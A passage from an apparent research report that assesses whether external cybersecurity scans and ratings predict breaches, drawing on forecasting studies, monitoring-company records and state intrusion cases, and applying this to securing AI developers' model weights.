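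Age is only one possible reason for the decline. Fesenko and colleagues matched organizations to internet addresses with software rather than by hand, and about one in ten matches was wrong in the sample they checked. They also deliberately made the task harder. A simple program could partly tell victims from non-victims by their names alone, so they favored non-victims whose names had fooled it. The non-victims also included organizations that did suffer an incident, but at least a year before or after the date in question. A model that only recognizes the type of organization that gets attacked would do poorly on those cases.

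However, the configuration data all came from December 2024. For incidents earlier that year, the model used measurements taken after the event, which may have made its results look better than those of a true forecast.

Some of the original signals had disappeared. At least four of the eleven blacklists were no longer maintained, and only about one mail server in 10,000 still forwarded email from anyone, so Fesenko and colleagues dropped the mail-server signal. A model of this kind therefore needs regular rebuilding as well as new training data. *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data* (2025), which tries to predict which ransomware groups threaten an organization, has a similar limitation because the groups and their preferred targets keep changing.

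Fesenko and colleagues also had a language model process news articles and podcasts about each organization and its country, which provide information that no scan does. The news alone gave an AUC of 71.4%, and combining it with the network data raised this to 81.3%. The news-based model predicted a larger share of attacks by states and political activists than of attacks by criminals, which makes sense if states attack in response to political events.

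This is one of the few results on forecasting state attacks, but it covers only attacks that became public. News about a dispute between two countries can help predict whom a state will attack, but it contains little information about whether the target's defenses will hold, which is what a security rating is meant to assess. Frontier AI developers are already obvious targets for states, so a model that predicts whom states will attack would add little in their case.

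The year 2026 may be a harder test. By mid-November, organizations that track software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to around 1,400 in less than 11 months.

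A model that counts known flaws on an organization's servers could overestimate risk as the lists of known flaws grow. The same server, with the same software, might have three listed flaws one year and seven the next, and a model fitted to the earlier year would rate the organization as riskier than before. Ranking organizations against each other, as Bitsight does, avoids this problem if the counts rise everywhere in proportion. The Michigan model also avoids it because it does not use lists of flaws.

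Ranking would not help if the surge also changed who gets attacked. If attackers can use new flaws within hours, an organization that installs updates within a week may lose much of its advantage over one that takes a month. Or the advantage may grow, because the slower organization would leave more flaws open. Even Fesenko and colleagues' test incidents end in 2025, which is too early to show which is happening.

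## Outside measurements checked against records from inside networks

Most organizations have no public breach in a given year, so breach records can't show how those organizations differ in security. Defenders' records are more detailed because they include attempted attacks and minor infections as well as serious breaches. If outside scans reveal how secure a network is, their results should match what defenders find inside it. Researchers can rarely test this because companies seldom share these records. The most direct tests come from one research project that had access to the records of a Dutch company that monitors its clients' networks.

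### How a monitoring company records incidents

The company puts sensors inside its clients' networks. Each sensor checks traffic against a long list of rules that describe known threats and sends an alert when one matches. Analysts in a security operations center review the alerts, group the suspicious ones into incidents, then investigate each incident and label its severity.

*Towards Outcome-Based Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Moore 2022), a report for the US Air Force, covers the records of more than 100 clients from 2009 to 2018. Analysts found only 1.2% of the alerts worth investigating, and 0.3% carried significant risk. Just 672 rules produced 80% of all alerts, and only 89 of those rules led to an investigation. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of an organization's security, and labeled incidents are a better one. Moore did not compare either measure with outside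 scans.

### A forecast for 101 organizations

In the Delft dissertation *From the Outside In*, Vermeer (2024) tried to predict the number of incidents inside a network from outside signals alone. The incident records covered October 2016 to January 2021.

The monitoring company had 207 clients. To find their internet addresses, Vermeer established each client's official name and looked it up in a commercial database that links addresses to organizations. This worked for 157 clients, and 101 remained after further checks. For organizations with 256 addresses or fewer, he compared the results by hand with the official European registry and found 8 errors in 8,914 entries. He did not have time to check larger networks this way, and errors may be more common there.

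He then collected 338 signals for each organization from existing internet scans and blacklists. The signals included faulty certificates, weak encryption and the 21 types of network service that Edwards and colleagues had compared with botnet infections. As in the Michigan experiment, each forecast used 60 days of signals. The Michigan model only sorted organizations into likely victims and others, but Vermeer's predicted how many incidents of each type the analysts would record over the next 60 days.

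The model used gradient boosting, which fits each new decision tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Vermeer trained it on the first half of the data, tested it on the following week, added that week to the training data, and repeated this until the data ran out.

He measured accuracy mainly by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0.

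| Incidents | Examples | Number | R², all forecasts | R², without nearly blank profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Adware, violations of network policy | 6,825 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| High risk | Attempted break-ins, botnet traffic, scanning inside the network | 5,039 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Successful hacks | Ransomware traffic, other signs of a completed compromise | 354 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The study's abstract gives only the 0.81, which Vermeer reached by leaving out about 20,000 forecasts for which at least 95% of the signals were zero. These mostly concerned small organizations, with a median of 24 internet addresses, compared with 804 for the rest. They had the same kinds of incidents as organizations with many visible systems, but their outside profiles were almost identical, so Vermeer argues that nothing could be learned from them. A rating company could reasonably decline to score such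 organizations, which would make 0.81 the relevant figure, but the figure for a buyer who wants a score for every supplier is 0.59.

Both figures are probably too high for an organization outside the training data. The same 101 organizations appear in the training and test data, and their outside profiles change slowly, so the model could identify a client from its profile and predict that client's usual number of incidents. The 60-day periods also overlap, and Vermeer describes no gap between training and test data. The incident counts used in training would therefore cover many of the same days as the counts to be predicted, and a real forecaster wouldn't yet have counts for those days. Vermeer reports no test on organizations left out of the training data, which would be needed to judge how well the model could rate an AI developer whose internal records nobody outside has seen.

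The results for successful hacks are weak even without these problems. Across all forecasts, the model was off by an average of 0.33 hacks. The organizations had an average of 0.20 hacks per 60 days, so predicting zero every time would have been off by only 0.20. This comparison is rough, because the test period may have had more hacks than the earlier years. Keeping only the most visible tenth of the test cases raised the R² for hacks to 0.70, but Vermeer still concludes that outside signals cannot accurately forecast successful attacks.

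He suggests that high-risk incidents are easier to predict because they are more directly related to security than adware is. But many of these incidents are attempted attacks, and an organization with more machines on the internet will attract more attempts even if it stops them all. The model may therefore be partly predicting how often attackers try.

### Which signals the forecasts relied on

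Vermeer used a method called SHAP to calculate how much each signal contributed to each forecast. About 43% of the total came from the numbers of reachable machines, open ports and encrypted services. Another 30% came from the types of service, with neutral ones such as ordinary websites contributing more than risky ones. Configuration faults, including bad certificates, contributed 14%. Blacklist data contributed only about 8%, whereas in the Michigan experiment it was the most informative part. Many of the Dutch organizations never appeared on a blacklist.

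So most of the forecast came from how much an organization had on the internet, and a much smaller part from how well it maintained those systems. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the number of addresses an organization held correlated only at about 0.1 with high-risk incidents and successful hacks. Vermeer removed that number from the model because it led to misleading forecasts. But the number of machines that respond to a scan measures exposure, and a company can't reduce it much without closing services its customers use.

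One client, a multinational media company, had more than a hundred visible machines with many certificate and encryption faults. It suffered a series of successful hacks, which the model failed to predict. The faults long predated the hacks, and many disappeared afterward, apparently because the company fixed them in response. A scan after the hacks would therefore have made the company look more careful than a scan before them.

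### An accuracy of 92% that misses nearly every incident

The same project produced an earlier and much less successful forecast. *Network intrusion prediction model using external data* (Förstel, 2021), a master's thesis that Vermeer helped supervise, reports 92% accuracy in predicting whether a given company would have at least one incident on a given day.

The study covered 60 companies, but many of them barely appeared in the outside data. Förstel had built a scanner, but the companies did not authorize her to use it, so she relied on reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for exposed services. Only 23 of the 60 companies appeared in the six types of report she had found most useful in her first trials.

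The accuracy is high because most days have no incident. The model found only 2.4% of the days with incidents. Based on the scores in the thesis, a model that always predicted "no incident" would have been right about 91% of the time. For successful attacks, the accuracy was 99.98%, although the model missed all 14 in the data. Förstel calls the main result useless for predicting incidents.

Her first trials had gone much better. In those, she used the same method to predict which companies would appear on Shadowserver's list of hacked websites, and the model found 86% of the cases. But only ten companies ever appeared on that list, and the two most prominent were a web host and an internet provider, whose customers ran the websites. Shadowserver had also supplied both the signals and the outcomes. A model that predicts one outside observation from another may therefore fail to predict what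 is in records from inside.

### Open ports at Fortune 500 companies

This distinction matters for a larger study that appears to link security management with security outcomes. In *The Effects of Security Management on Security Events*, Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman (2017) followed 480 of the Fortune 500 companies for 294 days in 2014 and 2015. Each day they counted every company's open ports with known vulnerabilities, reasoning that closing unneeded ports is cheap and mostly takes attention. They compared the counts with four signs of trouble: botnet activity, possible exploitation of a machine, suspicious outgoing traffic, and malware.

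With all four signs combined, they estimated

log(odds of an event) = company effect + day effect + event-type effect + 0.252 × log(open ports + 1)

By this equation, a company with many open ports has about 19% higher odds of an event on days when it has twice as many ports open. In separate tests, the link was strongest for suspicious outgoing traffic and weakest for botnet activity. There was no significant link with malware, perhaps because malware events were rare.

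These estimates compare ports and events on the same day, so they don't show which came first. To study changes over time, Nagle and colleagues used a hidden Markov model. It assumes that each company is in one of two unobserved states, more secure or less secure, and estimates the chance of moving between them from one day to the next. Having more open ports was associated with a higher chance of moving into the less secure state and a lower chance of recovering. This is some evidence that open ports come before security problems, although, as in the hospital study, a third factor could cause both.

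The events were also observed from outside, by an unnamed monitoring service that collected both them and the port counts from internet traffic. Nagle and colleagues state that an independent check confirmed that the service's data reflect the companies' internal networks, but they give no details. Their study shows that one visible sign of neglect correlates with visible signs of compromise, much as the botnet study did, but it does not show that either matches what the companies' own defenders saw.

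### Security measures that scans cannot observe

Scans can mislead even about software that is directly visible from outside. Moore describes a study of servers running OpenSSH, a common program for remote logins. Some operating system suppliers repair flaws in an old version of a program without changing its main version number. About 80% of the servers on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, had installed security updates immediately, but judged by the main version number, about 80% appeared to be more than three years out of date. The researchers could detect the updates only because OpenSSH on Ubuntu also reports its repair level, which many other programs don't.

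Other parts of an organization's security leave little or no trace on the internet.

| Property | Why a scan misses it | Closest outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for intruders | Sensors, logs and analysts are internal | None |
| Separation of internal networks | Firewalls hide what lies behind them | Which services are reachable from the internet |
| Passwords and access rights | Scanners do not log in | Leaked passwords, which may be out of date |
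| Vetting of staff | It concerns people, not machines | None |
| Speed of response to an intrusion | The response happens inside the network | How long infected machines stay on blacklists |
| Limits on copying data out | They act on internal traffic | None |

None of these four studies measured whether organizations that look well maintained from outside also do well on these properties. Like the rating companies, Vermeer treats visible neglect, such as an outdated mail server, as a possible symptom of wider neglect. That is plausible for software updates, which the same staff often handle throughout an organization, but less so for vetting employees, which is usually another department's job. He also writes that most signs of weak security originate inside the network and that using outside data probably loses information.

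### Intruders whom nobody detects

Records from inside networks, as well as public breach records, are likely to miss espionage. Vermeer and his colleagues interviewed 17 security professionals about how they write and manage detection rules. The interviewees generally believed that they were catching the threats to their networks, but they rarely found out about attacks they had missed. They kept up with new threats mainly by reading about incidents elsewhere and adding rules for them. Such rules may miss an intruder whose methods nobody has described yet.

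Suppose two organizations each suffer ten intrusions in a year. One detects nine and the other detects two. In the records, the second organization looks more than four times as safe as the first. A model trained on those records would associate the second organization's outside profile with good security and predict fewer intrusions at other organizations that resemble it.

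## Case reports of state intrusions and what a scan could have shown

Government reports and court records describe a few state intrusions in much more detail than a breach database does. They often explain how the intruder first got in, which makes it possible to ask whether a scan could have revealed the weakness beforehand. In each case below, officials or the company involved blamed a state, or prosecutors charged someone with a theft that would benefit a state.

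| Case | First way in | Visible from outside beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Malware sent to employees | No |
| Equifax, 2017 | Known flaw in a public website | Yes |
| Customers of SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered update from a trusted supplier | No |
| Email accounts hosted by Microsoft, 2023 | Logins forged with a stolen key | Hardly |
| Telecommunications networks, reported August 2025 | Known flaws in routers | Often |
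| Cisco firewalls, reported September 2025 | Unknown flaws in firewalls | The firewall, but not the flaw |
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | An employee's own access | No |

### Equifax and the flaw that strangers found in two days

The American credit bureau Equifax lost personal data on at least 145.5 million people in 2017. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the breach. On March 8, a government team warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, common software for building websites. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They got in but took nothing. In what Equifax calls a separate incident, attackers entered the same website on May 13 and went unnoticed for about 76 days.

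Equifax therefore had 66 days to install the repair between the warning and the start of the theft. It circulated the warning, but to an outdated mailing list that left out the people responsible for the website. Its own scan, a week after the warning, missed the flaw. A rating company could have missed it too. An outside scan often can't detect which version of a program like Struts is running, and a company that rules out intrusive tests, as Bitsight does, can't send the kind of request that would show whether the flaw is present. A rating company had a better chance of noticing that Equifax was slow to install repairs in general.

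According to TechBeacon, Bitsight's report of September 8, 2017, the day after Equifax disclosed the breach, gave the company a D for how fast it installed updates and an F for web application security. The D put Equifax in the bottom 30% of all companies, and the F put it in the bottom 10%. However, the F covered the previous 60 days, and the intruders had already been inside for about two months when that period began. The grade for updates is better evidence of an early warning because it had been getting worse for a year.

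The warning with the clearest date came from MSCI, a company that compiles stock indices, rather than from a scan. In 2016, MSCI gave Equifax 0 out of 10 for privacy and data security, while the rival bureaus TransUnion and Experian got 4.9 and 6.9. It removed Equifax from one of its indices that November. Consumerist's *Equifax Security Failings Were Flagged By Wall Street Firm* (2017) reports that MSCI had concluded that Equifax did not audit its security regularly, train its staff to recognize attacks or have an emergency plan for a breach, but a scan can't detect any of these failings.

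Slashdot's *Equifax Was Warned* quotes a Motherboard report that an outside security researcher scanned Equifax's public servers in late 2016 and within hours found a website that gave access to Americans' personal data. This weakness was separate from the Struts flaw, but it supports the idea that visible neglect in one place suggests neglect elsewhere.

Equifax's internal security failures also support this. The company had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but GAO reports that the device's certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, so the traffic passed uninspected. The attackers also found unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 more databases. Rating companies treat expired certificates as a sign of carelessness, and this one directly helped the intruders stay hidden, but it was on an internal device where no rating company could have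 seen it.

Krebs on Security (2018) reported a similar lapse in public view the following spring, when Equifax took two weeks to replace an expired certificate on its website for freezing credit files. The article argues that a company that leaves publicly visible faults unfixed for a long time probably isn't looking closely at its internal security either. It also quotes Mike Lloyd, an executive at the security firm RedSeal, who disagrees and compares an outside score to judging a building's fire risk from a photograph taken across the street. Equifax fits the article's view, but one company can't show how often externally visible security matches internal security.

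In February 2020 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, announced in *Chinese military personnel charged with computer fraud, economic espionage and wire fraud* that a grand jury had indicted four members of the Chinese military for the theft. The indictment alleges that they exploited the Struts flaw, hid behind about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, and took Equifax's database designs as well as the personal data. If these allegations, which are not court findings, are true, a military unit got in through a flaw that any competent criminal could have exploited.

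### Attacks through a supplier

Good upkeep would not have protected the customers of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service was in the company's network as early as January 2019. The service hid malicious code in Orion updates. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* says the updates gave the attackers a way into more than 18,000 organizations, and that the identified victims included at least nine federal agencies and almost 100 private organizations.

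Customers had good reason to trust an update that came from SolarWinds itself. Woods and Seymour found that installing updates quickly usually protects a company, but this update contained the malware. A customer that updated Orion promptly would have looked better in a scan than one that neglected to, despite being more exposed.

A rating of SolarWinds might have helped these customers more than ratings of themselves. But the tampering took place on an internal server that assembles the software. Graham's *The Bitsight Team Answers Your Questions About The SolarWinds Hack* reports that Bitsight's experts did not know how the intruders first got in, and it mentions no earlier rating of SolarWinds. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the intruders used stolen credentials to enter through the company's remote-access system. A scan can find such a system,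 but not the stolen password. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) records that the commission dropped the case for good in November 2025, so the allegation will not go to trial.

The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email involved a secret even further from public view. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, described the intrusion in a 2024 report. Hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens, the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. They used it to forge tokens and read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for government and business accounts too. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

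The board called the intrusion preventable and blamed Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. After the theft, the cloud security company Wiz traced the public half of the key to archived copies of a list that Microsoft publishes, and found that its certificate had expired in 2021. A very thorough outside scan could have flagged the expired certificate, but it would not have shown that someone had stolen the private half of the key.

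A rating of the State Department, one of the victims, would not have helped, because the stolen mail was on Microsoft's servers. The department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on detailed access logs that many Microsoft customers did not have.

### Routers and firewalls at the edge of the network

Routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways connect an organization's network to the internet, so they are among the easiest systems to see from outside. State groups often attack them. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published an advisory about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had broken into telecommunications and other networks around the world, mainly through routers. The agencies wrote that the hackers were succeeding with publicly known flaws and that nobody had yet observed them using unknown ones. One flaw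 the agencies listed had been public since 2018.

Of these cases, this campaign is the strongest evidence that ratings can be relevant to state attackers. Its targets included some of the most valuable intelligence sources in the world, yet the hackers could rely on the same neglect that rating companies look for. The advisory does not include the victims' ratings. Even a good scan could have missed some of the routers, since many accept management connections only from certain addresses.

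A month later the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to check their Cisco firewalls. An advanced attacker, whom Cisco linked to an earlier campaign that it considered state-sponsored, had exploited previously unknown flaws. CISA did not name a country. A scan before the order could have found the firewalls but could not have matched them to flaws that were not yet on any list. The firewalls' age was a partial clue, because Cisco had confirmed successful tampering only on older models without certain hardware protections, so a company that had replaced old equipment early was safer.

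The attackers altered some of the firewalls so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades. A scan after an upgrade would therefore have shown a properly maintained firewall, even though an intruder still controlled it. Similarly, GAO notes that when hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security attacked Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, the programs they left behind let them continue after the owners had repaired the original flaws.

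### People as the way in

It is unclear whether neglect visible from outside played any part in the attack on Sony Pictures. The FBI said in December 2014 that North Korea's government was responsible. Some private researchers doubted this at first, but in 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and alleged that the hackers had got in by sending malware to Sony's employees. The Michigan forecasting model had given Sony a high risk score, but the score was based on blacklists and configuration faults, which have little to do with whether an employee opens an attachment. The mail settings that rating companies check don't stop strangers from emailing a company's staff.

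Hackers breached the security company RSA in a similar attack in 2011, which the head of the National Security Agency later blamed on China. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* recounts how the hackers emailed two small groups of employees a spreadsheet that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash software. They then stole information that weakened the login devices RSA sold to other organizations. As with the theft of Microsoft's key, the victim was a valuable target partly because its secrets could help attackers get into other systems.

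Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, already had access to the company's systems. According to the US Justice Department, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software of the data centers where Google trains AI models. Meanwhile, he was in contact with Chinese technology companies and founded one himself. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets with the intention or knowledge that a foreign government will benefit, so the thief need not be acting on a government's orders.

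The personal account was with Google's own cloud service, so even someone who could watch all of Google's outside traffic would have had trouble spotting the uploads. Google found most of them only around the end of 2023, about seven months after they had stopped. A rating would not have helped, because the uploads could have happened even if Google's web servers had been flawless. Of these cases, this one is the closest to what an AI developer has to fear, although it involved technical documents rather than model weights.

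### RAND's attack routes, sorted by visibility

These cases cover only some of the ways to steal model weights. RAND's 2024 report groups its 38 attack methods into nine categories. The table splits the first category in two because known and unknown software flaws differ so much in visibility. The sorting and the judgments about visibility are this report's, not RAND's.

| Category | From outside | Reason |
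|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code through known software flaws | Visible on internet-facing systems | Servers often reveal which software they run |
| Running unauthorized code through unknown flaws | Invisible | No list contains the flaw |
| Using existing credentials | Partly visible | Some stolen passwords circulate, but a scan can't show whether they still work or whom an attacker could trick |
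| Undermining the access control system | Invisible | Secret keys and internal checks don't appear in a scan |
| Bypassing the main security system | Partly visible | An exposed database shows, but a forgotten internal copy of the weights doesn't |
| Attacks specific to AI | Partly visible | Anyone can query a public model, but not inspect the software and monitoring behind it |
| Reaching isolated networks, and eavesdropping | Invisible | A scan of the internet can't reach an isolated network or detect a listening device |
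| Physical access | Invisible | A scan doesn't cover locks, guards or hardware |
| Attacks through suppliers | Partly visible | Outsiders can identify and rate some suppliers, but not check what they ship |
| Human intelligence: bribery, extortion, planted employees | Invisible | It concerns people and their circumstances |

Some of these judgments depend on what counts as looking from outside. Satellite photographs and a visit to the street would show something about a data center's fences and guards, and job advertisements can reveal which security tools a company uses. Rating companies could collect such evidence, but it is very different from the scans on which they have tested their scores.

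An outside scan doesn't show five of the ten routes in the table, but the share of attacks it would miss could be higher or lower than half, because attackers use some routes much more than others. One route can also matter more than the rest combined. A developer with a serious known flaw in a public server might be easy to steal from even if it vets its staff well. The table also covers only how attackers first get in. At Equifax, the first step was visible from outside, but most of the damage came later, when the attackers moved between databases that the company hadn't separated.

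### How the cases became known

Warnings seem clearer after a breach than they did before it. Equifax's grade for software updates put it among the bottom 30% of companies, so a bank with 1,000 typical suppliers would have had about 300 with a grade at least that bad. Nearly all of them would have had no recorded breach that year.

In December 2018, Krebs on Security reported that FICO had exposed ExxonMobil's cybersecurity score in an email to subscribers. The score was 587, below the average of 637 for large energy companies and 687 for American businesses overall. A FICO executive replied in the comments that the number came from a test system and did not use current or complete data. Even so, if ExxonMobil had been hacked a month later, the score would have looked like an ignored warning.

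The same executive pointed out that the industry's principles for fair ratings forbid using an individual company's score in marketing. This protects the companies being rated, but it also keeps most ratings from before a breach out of public view. The ones that become public tend to come from leaks or from rating companies and their competitors, who have an interest in which cases get attention. A seller can mention a victim it had graded F and omit one it had graded A. A fair test would use every victim's rating from before the breach, along with the ratings of similar companies that had no breach.

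Case reports leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. The attack on SolarWinds' customers began in March 2020, according to *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, but was discovered only in December, after a cybersecurity company that was itself a victim noticed that someone had registered an extra phone for one of its employees. SC Media reports that more than a year after the discovery, the US government still couldn't say conclusively that the intruders were out of every federal network that had installed the update. At Equifax, the intruders allegedly deleted log files every day, and investigators could reconstruct the theft only because other logs survived.

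This probably makes known flaws look more important in state espionage than they are, because defenders know what an attack on a known flaw looks like and can search for it. Publicity has the opposite effect, because an ingenious operation such as the one against SolarWinds gets congressional hearings, while a routine theft through an old router may never be reported publicly. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the proportion of visible entry points in these seven cases can't be used to estimate the proportion in all state intrusions.

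### When a state needs an open door

The cases show that states use ordinary weaknesses when they are available. A known flaw takes little effort to exploit, and using it keeps more valuable tools in reserve. It can also help hide who is responsible because, according to GAO, attackers who use common tools are hard to tell apart. GAO also says that off-the-shelf tools are usually enough and that attackers tend to turn to custom-built ones when a target's defenses justify them.

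States can most easily rely on exposed weaknesses alone when many different victims would serve their purpose. An intelligence service that wants to track phone calls around the world can start with telecommunications companies that have neglected their routers, much as a criminal gang chooses its victims. Even a state with one target in mind will try the easy way first, as the attackers at Equifax apparently did. A poor rating is therefore a reason to worry about states as well as criminals.

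A good rating is much weaker evidence of safety from a state that wants something only one organization has. The hackers who wanted Microsoft's key or RSA's secrets could not simply move on to a company with worse security. If such an attacker finds no weakness visible from outside, it can try an unknown flaw, a supplier or an employee. Fixing the visible weaknesses still helps, because it makes the theft harder and gives the defender more chances to notice. But the top cyber powers can carry out many such operations a year, and the weights of a leading AI model could easily justify one.

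## What outsiders have measured and graded at AI developers

AI developers, like other technology firms, have public servers, code and policies that outsiders have scanned, searched and graded. The outsiders have found some serious security failures, but most of the grades have little to do with how well a developer protects its model weights.

### An open database and leaked keys

In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model, from outside. Wiz found about 30 internet-facing subdomains, most of which hosted harmless things such as the chatbot and a status page. It then checked ports beyond the two that websites normally use and took only minutes to find a database that anyone could read and control without a password.

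The database contained more than a million log entries, the oldest from January 6, with users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz does not mention any model weights, but its researchers avoided intrusive queries. They warn that an attacker might have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had set it up. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported it.

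An attacker would have gained little by stealing the weights of DeepSeek's main models, because the company publishes them. Akamai, a cloud company, lists models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta among the leading open-weight models of July 2026, which anyone can download and run. These developers still have secrets, such as unreleased models and training methods, and an intruder could tamper with a model before its release. But weight theft is mainly a risk for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, whose leading models Akamai lists as closed.

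A rating company's scanner could have found the same database, but the discovery would have had little effect on a rating, which averages such an opening with everything else even though an attacker needs only one. Open ports make up 10% of Bitsight's rating, so on the simplified scale used for Larkfield Payroll, falling from the 70th percentile to the bottom for open ports would lower a company's rating by only about 36 points.

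Later in 2025 Wiz searched public code for secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies that includes Anthropic. A secret is a key, token or password that a program uses to log in to another service. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the companies it analyzed had leaked at least one verified secret on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Wiz looked in places that ordinary searches miss, such as old versions of files, deleted copies of projects and the personal accounts of employees. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public code and only 14 members on GitHub. Another had 60 public projects and no leak, which Wiz takes as a sign that leaks are preventable. Wiz sells products that find these problems, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it counted only secrets it had verified.

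One of the leaks may have exposed model weights. In a deleted copy of a company's code, Wiz found an access token for about 1,000 of the company's private models on Hugging Face, a website for storing and sharing AI models. Models stored there normally include their weights, so an attacker could probably have copied the weights without breaking into anything. Other keys belonging to the company's employees had exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz does not name the company or indicate that any of the models was among the world's most capable.

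No signal in Bitsight's rating covers keys leaked in code, so the company could have had an excellent rating while the token was public.

### Commercial scores

The most detailed public grades for AI developers come from Cybernews, a website that covers cybersecurity. Its Business Digital Index gives companies letter grades based on its own scans, search engines for internet-connected devices, and the reputation of the companies' domains and internet addresses, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Cybernews graded ten providers of large language models. Half got an A, while OpenAI got a D and Inflection AI got an F, Business News Wales reports. Most had weaknesses in their hosting, and only Anthropic and AI21 Labs had no major problems.

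It is hard to tell what separates an A from a D. All ten providers had faults in their encryption settings, so having such faults can't explain the difference. Cybernews also reported 1,140 breaches at OpenAI. That number may be a count of leaked logins or records, since OpenAI can hardly have suffered that many separate intrusions. If so, companies with more staff and users would tend to have higher numbers, regardless of their security.

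A related study supports this suspicion. In February 2025, Cybernews examined 52 of the 60 most visited AI tools and found that about 85% had suffered a breach. Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025) adds that in the worst category, companies had an average of 1,332 stolen employee logins each, and every tool had problems with hosting and encryption. Because nearly every company did badly, these results do little to help a buyer choose between them.

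Cybernews also found that 35% of employees at the AI search company Perplexity were using passwords that had already appeared in a breach. This finding is more relevant to theft because attackers could try these passwords on Perplexity's own systems, though multifactor authentication might stop them.

Smaller rating companies publish scores too, but it's often unclear what they describe. OffSeq's *Is openai.com a Scam?* covers only OpenAI's website, which it gives 66 out of 100, or "Moderate Risk". Rankiteo's *OpenAI for Startups Vendor Cyber Rating & Cyber Score*, updated in 2026, gives 772 out of 1,000, or "Fair". Rankiteo lists OpenAI for Startups as a separate company with no employees, but it is a program that OpenAI runs.

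The larger rating companies mostly share their scores only with customers and the companies they rate. Panorays's public page about OpenAI shows "NA" in every category, from mail servers to cloud. SecurityScorecard's public pages about OpenAI and Anthropic show no score, but they give the size of each company's footprint.

### Where the weights are

SecurityScorecard attributes about 1,000 internet addresses to OpenAI (*OpenAI Inc Security Rating*) and about 3,300 to Anthropic (*Anthropic Security Rating*). The newest headlines on both pages are from 2025. OpenAI served far more users than Anthropic at the time, so these counts are a poor guide to how much computing each company does. This is probably because the counts leave out most of the machines that run the companies' models.

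Developers often train and run their models in cloud providers' data centers, where the computers that hold the weights may have addresses registered to the provider, or no public address at all. A rating of OpenAI may therefore describe its websites, login pages and office networks, but not the computers an attacker would most like to reach. Those systems still matter, because an intruder who takes over an employee's laptop may be able to reach the weights from there.

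Rating the cloud provider instead would not help, because most of the faults a scan finds on its network belong to its other customers. Google DeepMind is hard to rate for a similar reason: Google has its own data centers, but DeepMind's servers are only a small part of what Google has on the internet.

SecurityScorecard also lists Anthropic under "Retail". This may not affect Anthropic's score, since SecurityScorecard compares companies by the size of their footprint, but anyone who looked up the industry average would be comparing Anthropic with retailers. According to the same pages, 656 companies were monitoring OpenAI's rating and 76 were monitoring Anthropic's. Most of them are probably customers worried about their own data. A scan of a developer's public systems is better suited to assessing that risk than to assessing the security of the model weights.

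### Grades based on what developers publish

Several groups have tried to judge AI developers by reading their public documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives letter grades to nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies only on their safety frameworks, the policies describing how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies on what was publicly known about their safety work.

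| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, security only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 27% | 3% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 21% | 5% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 5% | 0% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not rated | 1% | 0% |
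| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Anthropic leads all three overall rankings, but the graders disagree about other developers. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings and far lower in AI Lab Watch's. Stelling and colleagues explain that they count only explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other graders also count things like published research.

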